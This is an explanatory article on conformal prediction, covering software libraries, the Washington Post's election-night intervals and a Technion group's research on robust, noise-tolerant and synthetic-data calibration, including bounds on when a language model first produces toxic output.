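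Two MAPIE releases in June 2024 fixed problems that affected the coverage guarantee. The entry for version 0.8.4 describes a fix "to ensure valid coverage for any number of calibration data", in the general class for conformity scores. A week later, version 0.8.6 added another fix, for infinite intervals and asymmetric scores. So before these releases, some of MAPIE's intervals could fall short of the promised coverage. The theorem guarantees coverage for intervals that use the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, and that guarantee does not apply if the software picks another one. The problem was probably worst for small calibration sets, where a difference of one rank has a visible effect.

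MAPIE has kept growing. It had 1,450 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Version 1.3.0 came out in February 2026, and the documentation moved to a new site starting with version 1.5.0. The developers' plans for 2026 go beyond intervals and sets to include tests of exchangeability and ways to control the error rate when a language model grades other models' answers. The library's home page still cites both the CQR and the APS paper among its 12 references.

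### An R package that returned almost every label

Cordier and colleagues say that Fortuna, a Python library, follows MAPIE's model. The R package predictset offers CQR, APS and RAPS. Version 0.3.0, which reached R's central archive on 19 March 2026, added an explanation of APS with and without randomization, according to its *Changelog*.

The package's APS had two defects at the time. It always added the label that crossed the threshold, as the formula in the gentle introduction does, and its randomized option drew random numbers for the calibration scores but not when it built the sets. On a test problem with four classes and exact probabilities, the sets covered 99.9% of cases but contained 3.90 of the four labels on average, which made them valid but almost worthless.

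A later release in 2026 made the sets match the calibrated scores and turned randomization on by default, as in Romano's paper. On the same problem, the average set fell to 2.69 labels and coverage to 88.6%. By default, the package still replaces an empty set with the most probable label, which is sensible for users but differs from the published method.

### Election night at the Washington Post

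The best-known use of CQR came before any of these libraries. On the night of the US presidential election in November 2020, the Washington Post published running estimates of the uncounted votes, with CQR intervals around them. According to Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021), this was the method's first real-world application. Lenny Bronner, a data scientist at the newspaper, built the model with John Cherian, a Stanford doctoral student in statistics.

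Early in 2020, *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post* (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020) described a model for the same election that computed its intervals from how precincts' results tend to vary together. By November the newspaper had switched to CQR. The code it released, *Election-Night Model*, uses quantile regression for the predictions and adds conformal prediction for the intervals.

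Election night is a hard test for the method because it violates exchangeability. The places that finish counting first tend to be small and have more in-person voting, so they are a poor sample of the places still counting. Bronner and Cherian therefore worked with changes in the vote since 2016, assuming that demographically similar counties would shift in the same way as those that had finished. They checked this on every presidential election from 1992 on and found that the predictions closely matched the results. Still, the intervals depended on this assumption and on past elections, not only on CQR's guarantee.

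The second gap was that CQR gives an interval for each county, while readers want to know about a whole state, such as Pennsylvania. Summing the county intervals would not work, because county errors partly cancel if they are independent and add up if they go in the same direction. Cherian, Bronner and Candès explain in *Election modeling in 2024* that their earlier approach combined the county results with a bell-curve model in which the errors of any two counties are equally correlated, a step that CQR's theorem does not cover.

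For the 2024 election, the three replaced much of this design. They called the previous model unstable and noted that the pattern of prediction errors changes from one election to the next. The new model predicts each county's margin and turnout with ridge regression, which works better with the 250 or so counties available early in the night. It combines these predictions with an extrapolation from partial counts, and simulates many possible sets of county results to get intervals for whole states.

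The Washington Post kept conformal prediction, but in a newer form that Cherian and Candès developed with Isaac Gibbs in 2023. This form guarantees coverage within groups chosen in advance. It still uses quantile regression, but on the ridge model's errors instead of the votes themselves. The Post's *elex-live-model* package, which succeeded the 2020 code, has settings for the new simulations, although its general description still mentions only quantile regression and conformal prediction.

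The newspaper kept the components of CQR but went back to predicting a typical value first and studying the errors afterwards, which Romano and colleagues had wanted to avoid. It computed each county's error from a model fitted without that county, which avoids the usual problem with training errors.

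## Romano's students and collaborators, 2020–2026

Romano returned to the Technion in 2021 as an assistant professor and got tenure in August 2025. Split conformal prediction needs enough correctly labeled calibration cases from the same distribution as the new cases. Much of his group's research concerns data that don't meet these requirements. In *Statistics-Powered Safe ML* (2025), a talk at a Technion conference, Romano sorted the problems into scarce labels, low-quality calibration data and data that drift after deployment. A €1.5 million European Research Council grant for a project called SafetyBounds runs from 2024 to 2029 and has supported several of his students.

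As of October 2025, Romano's curriculum vitae listed ten completed master's theses and seven doctoral students, six of whom had also done their master's in his group. Five of the doctoral students, Bat-Sheva Einbinder, Shai Feldman, Liran Ringel, Meshi Bashari and Roy Maor Lotan, led most of the papers below.

### Equal coverage across groups

Romano and his collaborators first dropped the assumption that average coverage is good enough. While still at Stanford, he worked with Barber, Chiara Sabatti and Candès on *With Malice Toward None* (2020), which presents a method for achieving the promised coverage within each of several predefined groups, such as patients of different ethnic backgrounds. They calibrate separately for each group, so that the rank argument holds within each one. Vovk and colleagues had described calibration by category in 2003. Separate calibration takes more data,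 since each group needs its own calibration cases, at least 19 for a 95% target.

### Altered inputs

Asaf Gendler's 2022 master's thesis, one of three theses under Romano in Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses*, deals with attacks that remove the true label from a prediction set. An attacker can make a classifier confident in a wrong label by changing an image too slightly for anyone to notice. The true label's score then rises above the threshold for inclusion. Gendler wrote the accompanying paper with Tsui-Wei Weng, Luca Daniel and Romano.

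Their method averages the score over many copies of the image, each with different random noise, so the average changes only slowly as the image changes. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker can move the image by a distance of at most ε. When the averaged score is converted to the matching point on a standard bell curve, the attack shifts it by at most ε/σ, so raising the threshold by ε/σ on that scale preserves coverage. For example, a threshold of 0.90 corresponds to 1.28 on the bell curve. If ε is half of σ, the threshold rises to 1.78, which corresponds to a score of 0.96.

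Two years later, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) corrected the method in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, showing that its guarantee fails in practice. The guarantee holds for the exact average over all possible noise, but software can only average a limited number of copies, and the original paper, which Romano also co-wrote, had no bound on the resulting error.

The repaired version uses the estimated average as the conformity score and adds a margin for sampling error, once for the clean image and once for the altered one. The margin is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N noisy copies and an error probability of β. With 256 copies and β = 0.001, the margin is 0.12, which raises the threshold from 0.90 to above 1. Since 1 is the highest possible score, the prediction set contains every label. With 10,000 copies, the final threshold in the same example is 0.99, but each prediction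 requires running the classifier 10,000 times.

Yan and colleagues found that the repaired method on its own produced only sets containing every label. They added a transformation that leaves fewer scores close to the threshold and a way to train the classifier for this kind of calibration. The sets became up to 4.4 times smaller on CIFAR10 and up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet, where the largest reduction still left about 59 of the 1,000 labels.

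Other researchers have since tried to get a valid guarantee with less computation. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) replaces the random noise with software that computes how much a network's output can change. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also address the amount of computation required.

### Wrong labels

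Calibration labels are often wrong too, for instance when doctors disagree about a scan. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argued in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that this usually does little harm. They took 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, calibrated on a single annotator's labels, and checked whether the prediction sets contained the majority's label. The single annotator disagreed with the majority on about 5% of the images. The sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target.

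Wrong labels tend to get high scores, which raise the threshold. If 5% of the calibration labels were wrong and the sets never contained a wrong one, they would have to contain 90/95, or 94.7%, of the right labels to reach 90% of all calibration labels. Some wrong labels do fall inside the sets, so the actual figure is lower. Einbinder and colleagues proved that coverage still holds under APS if the errors are spread evenly over the classes and the classifier ranks the labels in the right order. They proved the same for CQR if the noise and the outcomes both have symmetric distributions with a single peak and the estimated quantiles lie on the correct sides of the median.

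Errors that favour one label are more dangerous. In a simulation with ten classes, coverage fell below 90% when the 5% of labels that were wrong recorded the rarest class as the most common one. This could easily happen in medicine, where a tired reader may mark a rare abnormality as normal. The paper also proves that for any label noise, some conformity score makes coverage of the true labels drop. Its advice that users "should feel safe" with noisy labels therefore seems too strong for rare diseases. Feldman joined as joint first author for the 2024 journal version, which has the more cautious title *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*.

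Prediction sets with excess coverage are larger than they need to be. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023), which Romano did not coauthor, introduced methods that adapt to label noise to shrink these sets and protect against errors that would lower coverage.

In *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information*, Feldman and Romano (2024) use information that is available for the calibration cases but not for new ones, such as the annotator's experience. If inexperienced annotators corrupt more labels, the uncorrupted labels are an unrepresentative sample, and weighting them can correct for this. Standard weighting also requires the same information about each new case, but Feldman and Romano's method does not. Its guarantee assumes that the extra information fully explains which labels were corrupted, which users can rarely check. At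 the ICLR conference in 2026, Feldman, Bates and Romano published another method, which fills in corrupted labels while preserving their uncertainty.

### Sesia on outliers and training

Sesia, joint first author of the APS paper, kept working with Romano and also developed a separate line of research. In 2021 the two applied probability-based scores to regression, as the APS paper had suggested at its end. Their method estimates the whole distribution of a numerical outcome as a histogram and calibrates how much probability an interval must contain.

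In 2022, Einbinder, Romano, Sesia and Yanfei Zhou brought conformal prediction into the training of classifiers. They set aside part of the training data and penalized the classifier when the APS scores on that part were not spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if its probabilities were correct. In 2023, Sesia and Zhou, working with Ziyi Liang but without Romano, showed how the same held-out data can be used both to decide when to stop training a network and to calibrate it.

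The work on outliers began with a paper by Bates, Candès, Lihua Lei, Romano and Sesia, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2023. Its method ranks a new case against a reference set of normal ones. If only 2 of 99 reference cases look at least as strange as the new one, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 3%. Outliers in the reference set make p-values too large, so the test misses real outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano addressed this in 2025 with a strategy for cleaning the reference data. Sesia's *ICML 2025* (2025) reports this paper and another on predicting survival times, which he wrote with Vladimir Svetnik but not Romano.

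### Data that change over time

In 2021 and 2022, Bates and Angelopoulos developed risk control with colleagues other than Romano. Coverage measures only whether a set is right or wrong. That suits a diagnosis but not the outline of a tumour, where missing 2% of the pixels is much better than missing half. Risk control extends calibration to losses that measure how large an error is. The user chooses a limit for the average loss, and calibration finds the smallest sets that stay within it. In 2022, Romano joined Bates and Angelopoulos on a paper that gives an interval for each pixel of a reconstructed image.

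Those guarantees assume that calibration cases and new cases come from the same distribution. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, dropped this assumption for data that arrive one case at a time. Their method has a single setting, θ, that makes the sets larger or smaller. After each prediction, the true outcome arrives and the method updates the setting:

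new θ = old θ + γ × (loss − target).

With a target miss rate of 20% and a step size γ of 0.05, a miss raises θ by 0.04 and a hit lowers it by 0.01, so four hits offset one miss. The sum of the differences between loss and target equals the total change in θ divided by γ. Since θ stays within certain limits, the average loss approaches the target over a long run, even if an adversary picks the data.

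Isaac Gibbs and Candès introduced the update rule in 2021 for coverage alone. Feldman and colleagues extended it to other losses and to several losses at once. For numerical outcomes, they use it to adjust CQR-style intervals, moving both ends by an amount that depends on θ.

In one test, a network estimated the distance to the object shown at each pixel in video frames filmed on a road. The researchers trained it on 6,000 frames, then kept updating both the network and θ, and measured the results on frames 8,001 to 10,000. The intervals contained the true distance for 80.00% of the pixels, exactly the target, but they averaged 18 metres in length, which is a lot for a car that has to avoid nearby vehicles. The guarantee covers only the long run, so a method that returned every possible value four times out of five and nothing the fifth time would also meet an 80% target. Updating θ also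 requires the true outcome after each prediction, which rules out many uses in medicine.

In a newer preprint, Shalev Shaer, Yarin Bar, Prinster and Romano study how to detect such shifts. Shaer and Bar both wrote their master's theses with Romano.

### Scarce calibration data

Calibrating separately for each group or class quickly leaves too few cases in each. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) supplements the real cases with a large synthetic data set, such as images from a generative model. Treating the synthetic cases as real would void the coverage guarantee, because nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones. Bashari and Maor Lotan share first authorship with Yonghoon Lee of the University of Pennsylvania, and the other authors are Edgar Dobriban, also at Pennsylvania, and Romano.

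The method, SPI, maps each real score to a nearby synthetic one, within a window that depends on the real score's rank. Bashari and colleagues prove that this amounts to a simple rule: compute the threshold from the synthetic data, but keep it between two of the real scores. With 15 real cases, 1,000 synthetic ones and the paper's default setting, the limits are as follows:

- At a 95% target, the threshold may not fall below the largest real score, and there is no upper limit.
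- At a 90% target, it must lie between the 13th smallest real score and the largest.

The rank argument gives SPI a guaranteed coverage of 15/16 (93.75%) at the 95% target and 13/16 (81.25%) at the 90% target, however bad the synthetic data are. These guarantees are somewhat below the targets, and SPI's coverage gets close to them only when the synthetic scores resemble the real ones.

The main experiment used 30 ImageNet classes, with APS scores from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each class, the researchers calibrated on 15 real photographs and 1,000 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and tested on 500 real photographs. They repeated this 100 times. At a 95% target, calibrating on the real photographs alone always produced prediction sets containing all 30 labels. The table gives coverage and average set size for four of the classes. Its last column comes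 from the paper's results for real photographs at a 90% target, where the threshold is the largest of the 15 real scores.

| Class | Generated images only | SPI | Largest real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 95.2%, 3.9 labels | 96.8%, 5.8 labels | 94.2%, 5.4 labels |
| Beaver | 85.1%, 2.5 labels | 94.3%, 3.9 labels | 94.0%, 3.6 labels |
| Siberian husky | 56.7%, 2.3 labels | 94.1%, 4.2 labels | 94.1%, 4.0 labels |
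| Admiral | 0.6%, 3.6 labels | 93.6%, 5.8 labels | 93.6%, 5.6 labels |

The "admiral" class in ImageNet is a butterfly, but the image generator presumably produced naval officers. SPI worked even with these mismatched images. However, the last column shows that the generated images account for little of the drop from 30 labels to about five. Most of the drop comes from accepting a guarantee of 93.75% instead of 95%, and 15 real photographs are enough to provide the lower guarantee without any generated images.

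The generated images matter more at the 90% target, where real photographs alone give more coverage than requested. For lighters, SPI reduced the average set from 5.4 labels to 3.9, with 89.6% coverage. For huskies, the average fell from 4.0 labels to 2.4, but coverage fell to 80.4%, about the guaranteed minimum. Users still need some idea of how good their synthetic data are.

The synthetic data need not come from a generator. In a second experiment, on medical spending, the researchers used CQR scores, with an older survey panel as the synthetic data and 15 people per age group from a newer panel as the real data. Coverage was close to the 90% target in each age group.

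SPI still assumes that the real calibration cases and the new case come from the same distribution. Its guarantee holds on average or per class, not for every kind of input. A follow-up, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025), extends the approach to risk control, with protein structures as an example. Lee, Bashari, Dobriban and Romano have since written a preprint that applies it to testing many hypotheses at once.

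Einbinder, Ringel and Romano approached the same problem differently, using unlabelled data for risk control. They built on prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three others had introduced in 2023 without Romano. That approach needs unlabelled cases from the same distribution as the labelled ones, whereas SPI's synthetic data can come from a different distribution.

### Language models

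*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many responses to a prompt one can sample from a language model before it produces a toxic one, which may happen only after a hundred harmless answers. Hen Davidov was then Romano's master's student, jointly supervised by Ron Kimmel. The paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026.

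For each prompt, the method gives a lower bound on how many responses it takes to get an unsafe one, and the bound should be right for 90% of prompts. If each response independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe, the first 105 would all be safe with 90% probability, so the ideal bound would be 106.

The difficulty is that most prompts produce nothing unsafe within any affordable number of tries. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before some of the patients have died. Davidov and colleagues therefore adapt a conformal method for survival data by Gui and others, which does not involve Romano. A trial has to take its patients' follow-up times as they come, but here the researchers can decide how often to sample each prompt:

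1. On the training prompts, fit a model that estimates quantiles of the number of the first unsafe response.
2. For each calibration prompt, use this model to work out how many responses a useful check would take, up to a cap.
3. Select prompts at random, and sample either that many responses or none. Expensive prompts get a lower chance of selection: one that needs 400 responses has half the chance of one that needs 100, unless the budget is large enough to include it anyway.
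4. Weight each selected prompt by one over its chance of selection, and choose the highest quantile level at which the estimated share of wrong bounds is at most 10%.

A new prompt then needs only one query to the fitted model and no sampling at all.

The main test used 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for measuring toxic output. The first half of each sentence served as the prompt, and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, completed it. An automatic classifier judged which completions were toxic. The researchers used half of the prompts for training, a fifth for calibration and another fifth for testing. They generated 500 responses to each training prompt and about 30 million responses in total.

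Over five runs, coverage stayed close to 90% with little variation at every budget tested, and the bounds rose with the budget. The uncalibrated model gave needlessly low bounds. A simpler scheme that ignored the prompt when allocating samples gave invalid and erratic bounds at small budgets.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It falls below 90% by a margin that depends on the largest weight and the number of calibration prompts. In the paper's simulation, with 45,000 calibration prompts and weights of up to 10, the guarantee ensures only about 80% coverage with 90% confidence, although actual coverage was again close to 90%.

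The responses to one prompt may depend on each other, as in a conversation where an attacker keeps rephrasing the request, but the prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different things. A response counts as unsafe if the toxicity classifier flags it, and the classifier's mistakes are a form of label noise.

The most important practical limitation is probably that coverage is still marginal. An operator might want to skip further checks on the prompts with the highest bounds, but the 90% coverage may not hold for those prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn against this use and plan to work on guarantees for groups selected this way.
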